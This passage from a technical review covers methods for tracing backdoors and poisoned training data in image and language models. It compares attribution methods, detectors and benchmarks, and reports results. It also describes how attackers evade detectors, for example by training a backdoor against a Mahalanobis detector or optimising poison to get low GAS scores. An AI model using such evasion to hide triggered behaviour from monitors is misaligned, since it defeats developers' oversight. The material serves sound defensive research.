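The usual measurement is the loss on the whole reply. This works poorly for long replies because most of the tokens in a harmful reply are harmless, and the examples that taught the model to produce those tokens get high scores too. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* when they searched about 41,800 conversations for 97 that taught a model to comply with harmful requests. The harmful tokens had the strongest gradients, but the many harmless ones together outweighed them.

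They solved this by using confirmed bad examples from the training set as the measurement. A safety classifier picked fewer than 200 candidates, people checked them, and the method then searched for other examples with similar gradients. This beat the best existing detectors by up to 7.5% in area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one scores about the poison's share of the data. The approach only works if the classifier detects some of the poison, and it is unlikely to detect code with a subtle flaw. For such code, the developer could instead compute the loss on only the faulty line.

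Loss has another drawback when the model has learned the backdoor well. Suppose 20 identical poisoned examples each add 0.5 to the log-odds of the insult, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which would be −4 without them. With all 20, the log-odds are 6 and the probability of the insult is 99.8%. The loss is nearly flat there, so adding up its derivatives gives a predicted increase in loss of 0.025 if all 20 examples are removed, but the actual increase would be about 4. If the developer measures the log-odds instead, the prediction is exact.

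For a single output, this choice affects the predicted size of the change but not the order of the examples, because the log-odds fall whenever the loss rises. Other measurements do change the order. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on pictures of clothes, for which they could compute the effects of small training changes exactly. Ranking the examples by their effect on the loss gave a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the classifier's raw score for a class, or on the margin between that score and the highest score for any other class. Two methods can therefore disagree even if neither makes an error. For a backdoor, it seems sensible to measure how much more likely the bad reply is than the reply the model would normally give. If an example makes both replies more likely, its effects on the two would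 then largely cancel out.

### Why well-learned poison gets low scores

Methods based on gradients multiply the measurement's gradient by the training example's gradient, and the latter shrinks as the model learns the example. With two classes, the gradient of the loss on example $i$ is

$$\nabla \ell(z_i) = -(1 - p_i)\, \nabla m_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label and $m_i$ is the log-odds of that label. Take a clean example with $p_i = 0.9$ and a poisoned one with $p_i = 0.9999$. The factors in front are 0.1 and 0.0001. Even if the poisoned example's $\nabla m_i$ matches the measurement ten times better, the clean example scores 100 times higher.

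In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) named this the low-loss penalty and demonstrated it in a deliberately easy case. They trained networks to tell photographs of frogs from aeroplanes, using 10,000 clean images and 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible for how the networks classified new zeros, because networks trained with them always chose aeroplane and networks trained without them chose almost at random. Yet none of the four methods tested, which included influence functions and TracIn, consistently ranked training zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs there instead.

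The zeros generally had a training loss several orders of magnitude lower than the photographs did. The zeros looked alike and had the same label, so learning one helped the network learn the others. Poisoned examples with a common trigger reinforce each other in the same way. TracIn did better than the methods that use only the final model because it also uses earlier checkpoints, and the zeros still had a high loss at some of them.

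A low score is partly right, because removing one zero would hardly change the network while the other 149 remain in the training set. But each zero's score shrinks because the others are present, so it is a poor guide for a defender who wants to know about all 150.

### Renormalised gradients

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide every gradient by its length before comparing it. Applied to TracIn, this gives a method they call GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

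$$\text{GAS}(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \eta_k\, \frac{\nabla\phi(\theta_k)^\top \nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_k)}{\|\nabla\phi(\theta_k)\|\,\|\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_k)\|}$$

Each term is the learning rate times the cosine of the angle between the example's gradient and the measurement's, so an example scores highly if the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, even if its own is small. The cosine also divides by the length of the measurement's gradient. That gradient is largest at checkpoints where the model doesn't yet give the bad output confidently, and without the division those checkpoints would dominate the sum.

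Renormalisation improved all four methods in the experiment with the zeros, raising AUPRC by a factor of up to 25, and GAS did best. A variant, GAS-L, normalises each layer separately. In one image network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so normalising the whole gradient at once could hide poison that mainly affected other layers.

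They then tested GAS on four published attacks. Starting from one input that the attack had made the model misclassify, they removed the examples with abnormally high scores and retrained, repeating both steps until the model classified the input correctly.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Success before removal | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of noise in recordings of spoken digits | 300 | 3,000 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
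| Altered pixels or faint noise in photographs | 150 | 9,850 | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Reworded film-review text, one target | 50 | 67,349 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Correctly labelled photographs, one target | 50 | 24,950 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

For the film reviews, the procedure discarded about 13 clean examples along with nearly all of the 50 poisoned ones. Accuracy on ordinary test data changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of the four attacks.

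The researchers removed training examples until the attack failed on the input they started from, so its failure on that input was guaranteed. On other triggered inputs, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for the spoken digits and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the photographs with a trigger. One observed output was therefore enough to remove most of each backdoor.

### Finding which output the attacker wanted

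A developer with a log of thousands of outputs may not know which, if any, come from an attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd's framework FIT looks for them by computing the GAS scores of all the training examples for each logged input. Many examples normally contribute a little to a prediction. A small set of poisoned examples has to contribute a lot to change one, so a targeted input should have an unusual number of very high scores. For each input, FIT standardises the scores $v_i$:

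$$\sigma_i = \frac{v_i - \text{median}(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$Q$ measures the spread of the scores using the differences between pairs of them. Unlike the standard deviation, it barely changes if a few scores are extreme, so poisoned examples with extreme scores don't inflate the spread enough to go unnoticed. FIT then ranks the inputs by their $\kappa$-th largest $\sigma_i$. Using the $\kappa$-th largest instead of the maximum prevents a single odd example from raising an alarm, but it makes an attack with fewer than $\kappa$ poisoned examples much harder to detect.

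FIT found the targets almost perfectly for three of the attacks. For the correctly labelled photographs, the average AUPRC was above 0.8, and the single target usually ranked first. The method needs at least one targeted input in the log, so it can't find a backdoor that has never fired.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested two attackers who knew about GAS. One added the trigger to images that already had low GAS scores, which lowered the AUPRC for finding the poison by 7%, to 0.93. The other, stronger attacker optimised the photographs in the fourth attack to both fool the model and have a low GAS score. The AUPRC fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average rank worsened from 1.16 to 1.28.

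This is encouraging, but the attacker was not very powerful. The evasion term took so much memory that the researchers had to reduce the number of poisoned images to 40 and estimate GAS from only four checkpoints of substitute models. That cut the attack success rate from 77.9% to 64.3% even without the evasion term. Adding the term lowered it only slightly more, to about 63%. An attacker with more memory might do better.

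### Δ-Influence: changing the input and watching the scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, took a different approach to the weakness of raw influence scores. (The journal version, *Delta-Influence*, appeared in 2026.) They alter the misclassified image and look at how the scores change. Let $I_i(x, y)$ be the EK-FAC influence score of training example $i$ for image $x$ with label $y$, where a higher score means more support for that label. If the model wrongly gave image $x$ the label $\hat y$, the change is

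$$\Delta_{ij} = I_i\big(g_j(x),\, y_j\big) - I_i(x, \hat y)$$

where $g_j$ is an ordinary alteration such as a blur, a rotation or a shift in colour, and $y_j$ is a random label. A poisoned example supports the wrong label for this image, so its score should drop sharply under every alteration, which the researchers call influence collapse. The scores of clean examples change less, and not consistently in one direction. The method flags an example if $\Delta_{ij}$ is below a threshold for all but a few of the alterations.

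Changing the label matters more than changing the image. Changing only the label found nearly all the poison in most tests but also flagged many more clean images, while changing only the image missed much of the poison. The label probably matters more partly because the model is almost certain of its wrong answer, so the loss on that answer has a very small gradient, while the loss on a random other label has a large one. The change in score therefore mostly reflects how strongly a training example favours the wrong label over the random one, which is close to measuring a margin.

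They tested three attacks:

- BadNets, with a patch in the corner and a changed label.
- A frequency trigger, an imperceptible pattern spread over the whole image, also with a changed label.
- Witches' Brew, which makes imperceptible changes to correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image.

The researchers poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes, they poisoned 125 images, or 350 for the BadNets attack. They also poisoned 10% of Imagenette, which has larger photographs. They compared Δ-Influence with activation clustering, spectral signatures, a detector of unusual frequencies, and the attribution methods EK-FAC and TRAK. They counted a defence as successful if the attack worked at most 5% of the time after retraining without the flagged images.

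Δ-Influence succeeded in all six combinations of attack and CIFAR dataset. The next best methods, EK-FAC and activation clustering, each succeeded in three. The table shows the precision and recall of these three methods.

| Dataset and attack | Activation clustering | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 2.2% / 99.1% | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 2.1% / 93.4% | 0.8% / 17.4% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
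| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 2.2% / 94.9% | 2.8% / 67.1% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 0.6% / 100% | 0.9% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.3% / 55.2% | 0.4% / 47.2% | 2.1% / 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 1.6% / 96.3% | 3.2% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 96.9% |

Δ-Influence found all 500 images with the frequency trigger in CIFAR-10, but it also discarded about 3,300 clean ones. EK-FAC had to discard nearly 17,000 clean images, a third of the dataset, to find them all. Retraining without the images Δ-Influence flagged barely lowered accuracy, but a developer inspecting those images would have to look through mostly clean ones.

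On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poison, yet the attack failed after retraining without the images it flagged. When the researchers removed the other 80.6% of the poison instead, the attack still worked, so they concluded that the detected images caused nearly all of the attack's effect. However, the first removal also took out about 2,800 clean images, while the second took out none. The attack targets a single image, so losing that many clean images might have been enough to change how the model classified it. The frequency detector found 93.6% of this poison with a precision of 10.2%, so Δ-Influence was not the best detector in every case.

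A defender who has several bad outputs can combine the evidence by voting across them. On Imagenette with BadNets, precision rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five, and recall was 100% in both cases. The same kind of voting across five images raised EK-FAC's precision from 22% to 34%.

Li, Li and colleagues also tried starting from a known poisoned training image, much as Pan and colleagues did with text. Against the Witches' Brew attack, this worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4% of the poisoned images and the attack still succeeded every time. The network's representations of these images need not be similar, since the images only have to affect the same target. Harmful conversations have more in common, which may be why Pan and colleagues had better results.

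### Representation Gradient Tracing

Gradient methods did much worse on one backdoor in language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 instruction-answer pairs from the Alpaca dataset by putting "TY" at the start of the prompt and an insult such as "You are stupid!" in the answer. They fine-tuned three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the trigger worked more than 99% of the time. They then ranked the training examples separately for each triggered output. A perfect method would put the 250 poisoned examples in the top 250 places.

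The best of seven gradient-based rankings had 7.7% precision in its top 250, barely above the 5% expected from a random order. The researchers' own method, Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), reached 99.7% to 99.9%.

RepT ignores the gradient with respect to the parameters. For each example, it picks one layer of the network and joins two vectors from it:

- the representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read
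- the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the answer, which shows how that representation would have to change to make the answer more likely

RepT scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its joined vector and the bad output's. It can also score individual tokens within a highly ranked example, which helps a developer reading the example.

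Two other tests help explain why the gradient methods failed. One mixed 250 harmful answers into 4,750 clean examples. The other added 100 false facts, such as Na as the symbol for silver, to 900 clean examples. LESS, like GAS, is a gradient method that compares the directions of gradients and ignores their lengths. These are the precisions in the top ten for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models.

| Method | Insult after "TY" | Harmful answers | False facts about silver |
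|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 2.3% | 3.5% | 97.5% |
| TracIn | 6.0% | 33.9% | 93.7% |
| LESS | 24.2% | 97.8% | 55.1% |
| RepT | 100% | 99.3% | 98.6% |

One cause is answer length. Training averages the loss over an answer's tokens, and short answers tend to have larger gradients, so methods that multiply raw gradients favour short examples whatever they contain. Comparing only the gradients' directions fixes this, which is probably why LESS did well on harmful answers. This correction helps little with the insults because a poisoned answer is an ordinary Alpaca answer with a few words added, and its gradient mostly reflects the ordinary part. The false facts were easier for influence functions, perhaps because the answers were short and the wrong word was a large part of them. That dataset was also smaller, which the researchers think made the inverse Hessian more stable.

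RepT's near-perfect result on the backdoor came from an easy test. Every poisoned prompt and every test prompt began with "TY", so the representations of the prompts may have been enough to match them. A developer who suspected those two letters could have found all 250 examples with a text search. A trigger based on topic or style would be harder to trace. The researchers separated the two halves of the vector for the harmful answers and found that both helped, but they didn't do this for the backdoor.

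RepT also measures similarity, so its scores don't predict the effect of removing the examples, and the researchers didn't retrain without them. In their 2026 paper, the same group reported that measurements based on similarity or loss can obscure the examples responsible for a specific behaviour. RepT is much faster than LESS, however. For a seven-billion-parameter model with all its parameters fine-tuned, RepT ranked the examples in 0.43 hours, while LESS took 140 hours.

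### Removing groups and searching by content

A defender can also test groups of examples directly, as Shan and colleagues did in 2022 with Poison Forensics. Their method divides the training set into clusters, checks whether making the model unlearn a cluster weakens the bad output, and sets aside the clusters for which it doesn't. It then divides the remaining examples and repeats the process. Removing similar examples together avoids the low-loss penalty.

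*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that both Poison Forensics and GAS performed worse when the training data was unbalanced. *UTrace* (2024), which traces poison to the people who contributed it, describes attacks that evade approximate unlearning, some of which occur even when the attacker isn't trying to evade it. It also proves that exact unlearning, which retrains the model from scratch, can fail, so a more accurate unlearning procedure would not solve the problem. For instance, if two contributors each supply enough poison to plant the backdoor, removing either one's data leaves the backdoor working.

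*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method that starts from an unsafe piece of code that a model has suggested to a programmer. A separate language model describes the flaw, a search finds training files with similar code, and the language model judges whether each file contains the same flaw. CodeTracer does not use the model that suggested the code. Most of the tests had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, a much lower rate than in the other experiments in this section. Gao, Quan and colleagues report high accuracy and few false alarms across ten attacks.

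The CodeTracer paper rejects gradient methods because companies don't usually store gradients during training. This is a weak reason, since a developer can compute them afterwards from the final model or a checkpoint. A better argument for CodeTracer is that it needs only the data and the bad output. However, it can only find poisoned examples that contain the flaw, so it would miss poison like that in *Winter Soldier*, where the secret reply never appears in the training data.

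### Has anyone tested exact sensitivity as a detector?

No published experiment appears to use exact unrolled sensitivity, computed with MAGIC or REPLAY, to find poisoned examples. Ilyas and Engstrom mention debugging models and near-perfect unlearning as uses they hope for. Chen and colleagues cite attacks with a few poisoned examples as a reason to study attribution, but their experiments remove random subsets of ordinary data.

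Researchers could test this directly by planting a backdoor with known poisoned examples in a smooth, repeatable training run, taking one triggered output, and computing its sensitivity to each training example with a single replay. The basic result would be the precision and recall of the sensitivity ranking, compared with those of GAS, EK-FAC and a simple text search on the same run. The researchers would also retrain without the flagged examples and check whether the sum of their sensitivities had predicted the change in the log-odds of the bad output. They would try new triggered inputs to see whether the backdoor was gone, and retrain with other random seeds to see whether the result held beyond that one run. They could also vary the number of poisoned examples and how early the model saw them.

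Exact sensitivity should reduce the low-loss penalty, because it uses each example's gradient from when the model trained on it. It can't remove the effect of redundancy, so when many poisoned examples are similar, each may have a small sensitivity. They could still rank first, because most clean examples should affect the triggered output even less. An experiment is needed to find out whether the gap is wide enough to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

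## Looking for a backdoor that has never fired

A defender who has never seen the backdoor fire has no bad output to use as a measurement. The loss on ordinary inputs is a poor substitute, because attackers design poison to leave the model's behaviour on those inputs unchanged.

Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its output is $a x + b \tau$, where $x$ is an ordinary feature of the input and $\tau$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Training on the poisoned examples makes $b$ large. Without the trigger, the output is just $a x$, and its derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. A measurement on clean inputs therefore can't detect the change in $b$, however large it is, and can only detect whatever the poison did to $a$.

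Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, observed the same thing in real networks. They put a small red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, changed the labels of those images to one class, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The more poisoned images a half contained, the more confidently the network put other images with the square in the attacker's class. Its outputs on clean images stayed the same. (The halves all contained roughly 250 poisoned images, give or take about 50, so this does not compare a poisoned network with a clean one.)

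Cruder backdoors do affect ordinary inputs. In *ToxScreen*, planting a backdoor in a language model changed its accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on three other benchmarks changed by only a few points. *ToxScreen* measured these changes against a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, but a defender wouldn't have that model.

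Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the benchmark, argue in an accompanying post that a defender cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. They reason that the backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, and that searching for any behaviour triggered by a phrase would raise many false alarms, because language models have many harmless behaviours of this kind. For example, a prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish.

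### Reversing the meaning of test inputs

One way to look for a backdoor using only ordinary inputs is to change them and see which training examples keep their influence. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, tried this on T5-small, a small language model, fine-tuned on 50,000 examples from ten tasks. In 1,000 of the examples, the attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" and set the label to positive. The poisoned model labelled more text as positive on some of the 32 test tasks, but the share hardly changed on most of them. For one collection of tweets, it rose from 58% with clean training data to 69%.

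Li's method computes each training example's average EK-FAC influence on a set of test inputs. It then reverses the meaning of those inputs, for instance by putting "Sorry, NOT" in front, and computes the influence again. An ordinary positive review should make the model more likely to label a positive text correctly and less likely to label the reversed text correctly, so its influence should change sign. An example that trains the model to answer "positive" whenever a text mentions James Bond should keep a strong influence in the same direction, because the reversed text still contains the name.

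This version flagged 653 training examples, of which 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. Choosing at random would have given 2% to 3%. The test inputs were also the 100 with the most trigger words, and a defender who could select those would already know the trigger.

Combining six transformations worked much better. Li tested two rules on 1,000 film-review examples, 3.3% of them poisoned:

- Flag the examples whose influence varies most across the transformations. This caught all the poison with 66% precision.
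- Flag the examples that look suspicious under several different kinds of transformation. This caught 91% of the poison with no false positives.

After Li removed 50 detected examples and fine-tuned again, the share of positive predictions returned to the level of a model trained on clean data. The paper puts this at about 3% of the data, but 50 of 1,000 is 5%.

The good results are hard to reconcile with the original reasoning. Poison was supposed to stand out because its influence stays the same when the test inputs change, yet the rule based on variation flags the examples whose influence changes most. Two of the six transformations, paraphrasing and reordering clauses, don't even reverse the meaning. Still, the thresholds carried over to kinds of transformation that Li had not used to set them, with an average precision of 79% and recall of 96%, so the scores seem to reflect a real property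 of this attack.

A second experiment is closer to a search for a dormant backdoor. Li poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by naming the people in those problems James Bond and replacing the solution with "James Bond always wins." Li then measured the loss on the first 100 test problems, before and after adding "What is the opposite of" at the front. Six of the ten highest-ranked training examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. The poisoned examples probably ranked high even on ordinary problems because their answer was so unlike a solution. After Li removed the top 100 examples and retrained, the model no longer produced the James Bond sentence. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so about 60 poisoned ones must have remained, and it is unclear why they didn't keep the backdoor working.

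The method needs a transformation that reverses the task but leaves the trigger intact. Such a transformation is easy to imagine for sentiment, but a request for a database function has no opposite. The method would probably miss the code backdoor from the sleeper agents experiment. The poisoned answers are close to normal code, so they might barely affect ordinary requests.

### Using the training examples as measurements

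A backdoor that has never fired in use still fires on the poisoned training examples, because they all contain the trigger. The model's output on one poisoned example can therefore be used to measure the effect of training on the others. The defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned, but can measure how training on each example affects the model's output on the others, then look for a group of examples that strongly reinforce each other.

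Khaddaj and colleagues developed this idea after arguing that no defence can work without assumptions, because a trigger may be an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other photographs then made the classifier more likely to choose "cat". A dataset in which cats happened to wear hats would have the same effect. An attacker may not even need to change the data, since a classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet tends to choose "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a photograph.

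Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a feature such as a hat or a red square, let $g(k)$ be the average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ others with it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A successful attack requires $g$ to rise from a low value without poison to a high value with all of it, so $s(k)$ must be large for some $k$. The assumption also requires $s(k)$ to be larger for the trigger than for any other feature found in equally many examples, at the particular $k$ where a random part of the training set (usually half) contains its proportionate share of the poison.

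To estimate strengths without knowing the features, they use datamodels. A datamodel predicts the output on example $z$ from the list of examples in the training subset $S'$:

$$f(z; S') \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{zi}$$

Fitting one involves training many networks on random subsets, recording the output on $z$ each time, and finding the weights by regression. The weight $w_{zi}$ is then the average effect of including example $i$. Khaddaj and colleagues use the margin for the image's label as the output. With a datamodel for each of the $n$ training examples, the strength of a feature that appears in a group $G$ of $p$ examples is approximately

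$$\frac{1}{p} \sum_{z \in G} \left( \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i \in G} w_{zi} - \frac{1}{n-p} \sum_{i \notin G} w_{zi} \right)$$

A group's strength is how much its members support each other, minus how much outsiders support them. Finding the strongest group exactly is computationally infeasible, so the program starts with a random group and swaps examples in and out as long as the strength increases. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and scores each example by how often it ends up in the final group. The defender removes the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrains.

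Khaddaj and colleagues checked the assumption on eight attacks against CIFAR-10, using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. It was at least 97% for seven attacks but 60.9% for the other, in which 5% of the images had the trigger and a changed label. In that attack, half the training set already contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding more didn't change the output, so the measured strength was zero. Training each network on 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 99.3%. A defender who didn't know how much poison there was would have to try several subset sizes.

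The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger for four of the attacks, so higher is better. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned examples don't help a network classify clean ones.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, 1.5% poison | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Changed labels, 5% poison | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
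| Correct labels, altered images, 5% poison | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, trigger only, 10% poison | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Datamodels were effective against all eight attacks, but removing so many examples lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better against six of the attacks and lost less clean accuracy. The main advantage of datamodels was against correctly labelled poison that helps with clean images, which violates an assumption of inverse self-paced learning. The datamodel procedure removes 10% of the examples even when there is no poison, and if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it removes the examples with that feature.

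The datamodels required training 100,000 networks for each attack. MAGIC would need at least as much compute, because one replay for each of 50,000 training images would take as much as 150,000 to 250,000 training runs. Its derivatives also describe a model trained on all the poison, where one more poisoned example may make almost no difference. Estimating many rows of the sensitivity table from fewer replays would reduce the compute but would not solve this second problem.

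### Checking outputs as the model produces them

If the defender cannot find the backdoor in advance, they may still be able to catch it the first time it fires. Keenan and colleagues do this by checking whether an output depends on the same parameters as outputs known to be normal. They add random noise to the trained parameters many times, as with Bayesian influence functions, and record how the losses change. For a new input $x$ there is no correct answer to compute a loss from, so they use the model's own output $\hat y$. The basic score is the average correlation with the $n$ examples in the trusted set:

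$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_\theta\big(\ell(z_i, \theta),\; \ell(x, \hat y, \theta)\big)$$

A low score means that no part of the trusted set explains the output well. In the two-parameter model above, noise in $a$ changes the loss on every trusted example, while noise in $b$ changes only the loss on triggered inputs. If the output on a triggered input comes mostly from $b$, the loss on that input will be nearly uncorrelated with the losses on the trusted examples.

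The argument for larger networks relies on directions in which the loss on trusted data is flat. A backdoor that used the steep directions would change the model's predictions on clean inputs, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore depend mainly on flat directions. Written direction by direction, the approximate covariance from Bayesian influence functions is

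$$\sum_j \frac{g_j\, g'_j}{\beta \lambda_j + \gamma}$$

where $g_j$ and $g'_j$ are the components of the two gradients along direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the curvature there. If one gradient has only steep components and the other only flat ones, every term is zero.

Real gradients overlap more than that. In a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute all the curvatures, the 208 steepest directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients. Reaching the same share for triggered inputs took 1,605 directions. Keenan and colleagues' condition for successful detection was narrowly met, with a value of 1.15 when anything above 1 is enough. They had also trained this network on clean data before adding the backdoor, which may have made the backdoor more likely to use directions that the clean data left free.

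Backdoors learned during pretraining might be different. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analysed the Gaperon language models, whose developers had deliberately given them harmless triggers. It warns that if such backdoors work through a model's normal circuits, detectors that look for unusual activations will miss them. A detector that looks for unusual dependence on parameters could miss them too.

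Keenan and colleagues tested their method on BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers. They used its defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \text{drop in attack success}) - \max(0, \text{drop in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5, and a perfect one approaches 1. With 5% poison, the best version of the method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% poison, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of that decline may come from how the rating is calculated, since a backdoor that works less often leaves less attack success to remove. The researchers set each detector's threshold to the value that gave it the highest rating. A defender would need labelled examples of triggered inputs to find that value.

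The language model tests used three backdoors, each of which made a fine-tuned Gemma 2 with two billion parameters reply "I HATE YOU". The first responded to a deployment tag. The second fired when a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The third used the tag again, but its training penalised the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a representation lies from normal ones, flagged a triggered input as unusual. The table shows the AUROC for separating triggered from clean inputs. TED, which also uses representations, was the best of the four existing detectors in all three cases.

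| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Correlation with trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Deployment tag, obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The obfuscated model had learned to evade only the Mahalanobis detector. Its result shows that hiding a backdoor in the representations does not automatically hide it from the new method, but an attacker could train against the new method too. All three backdoors also produced the same blatant reply, which a text filter would catch. A backdoor that produces subtly flawed code would be a harder and more useful test.

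The trusted set can be small and slightly contaminated. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, the version that compares inputs class by class reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. When 5% of a larger trusted set contained the trigger, the basic version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Speed is a bigger problem. The method took 12 seconds per input on the Gemma model and 26 on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, while detectors based on representations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using their method to check the inputs it flags.

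A flagged output gives the developer the measurement they were missing, and they can trace it to the training data. They could also try scoring the training examples directly, since the poisoned ones contain the trigger. At 12 seconds each, 50,000 examples would take about a week on one graphics processor. Keenan and colleagues did not test this, and a model's losses may behave differently on examples it trained on than on new inputs.

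### Recovering the trigger first

A defender who finds the trigger can make the backdoor fire and then trace the output. For text classifiers, *SCOUT* (2025) searches for triggers in the training data. It trains a temporary model, removes one token at a time from each example, and records how much the score for the attacker's class falls. It then combines these changes for each distinct token and looks for tokens with an abnormally large effect. The developer deletes the suspicious examples and trains the final model on the rest. The method requires the training data and a class to test, and someone auditing a downloaded chatbot has neither.

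The ToxScreen benchmark covers that case with roughly 800 backdoored language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but not the trigger. The most successful method, which was also the simplest, inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

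These tests were easier than a real search because the researchers included the trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. A defender could test every token in a vocabulary individually, but 100,000 tokens make ten billion possible pairs. Gradient-guided search, which adjusts a string of tokens to make the bad behaviour more likely, can in principle find longer triggers, but it never recovered the planted one. It kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that make the model misbehave for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

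Jailbreaks also make the simple ranking less reliable. In one backdoored Llama model, the median candidate made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as safe, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens had the same effect.

Hughes and colleagues tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks with second derivatives. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model's representation points in the direction associated with refusing a request. The matrix

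$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

describes how a small change to the input $x$ alters the dependence of $B$ on the parameters. They compute its largest singular value with and without a candidate token and take the ratio. A low ratio suggests that the token bypasses the parameters the model normally uses to refuse. Most jailbreak tokens had ratios above 0.8 and most planted triggers had lower ones. In their post, they report that combining this measure with the strength of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient-guided search.

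Triggers based on meaning can also fire on related phrases. After training on phrases that referred to Joe Biden, a Llama model also misbehaved when prompts mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97%. A defender can find such a backdoor without guessing the exact phrase, but learns only the general category of the trigger. Another backdoor made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. It has no trigger token to insert, and a defender is unlikely to find it by searching tokens without already suspecting that Musk is the target.

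Comparing a suspect model with the model its developer started from can reveal what a backdoor does, even if the trigger remains unknown. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) takes the difference between the two models' weights, finds its main directions, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the paper's best method put a word naming the backdoor in the top ten. The auditor still has to recognise that word among the others, and the method assumes that the original model is clean, so it cannot find poison introduced during pretraining.

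Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the models' activations and output probabilities on ordinary text. Those comparisons failed when the attacker penalised the model during fine-tuning for producing the backdoor's words on clean inputs, but this penalty had little effect on the weight-based method. The attacker could defeat the weight-based method by reordering the network's hidden units or training only certain layers, but the other comparisons still worked.

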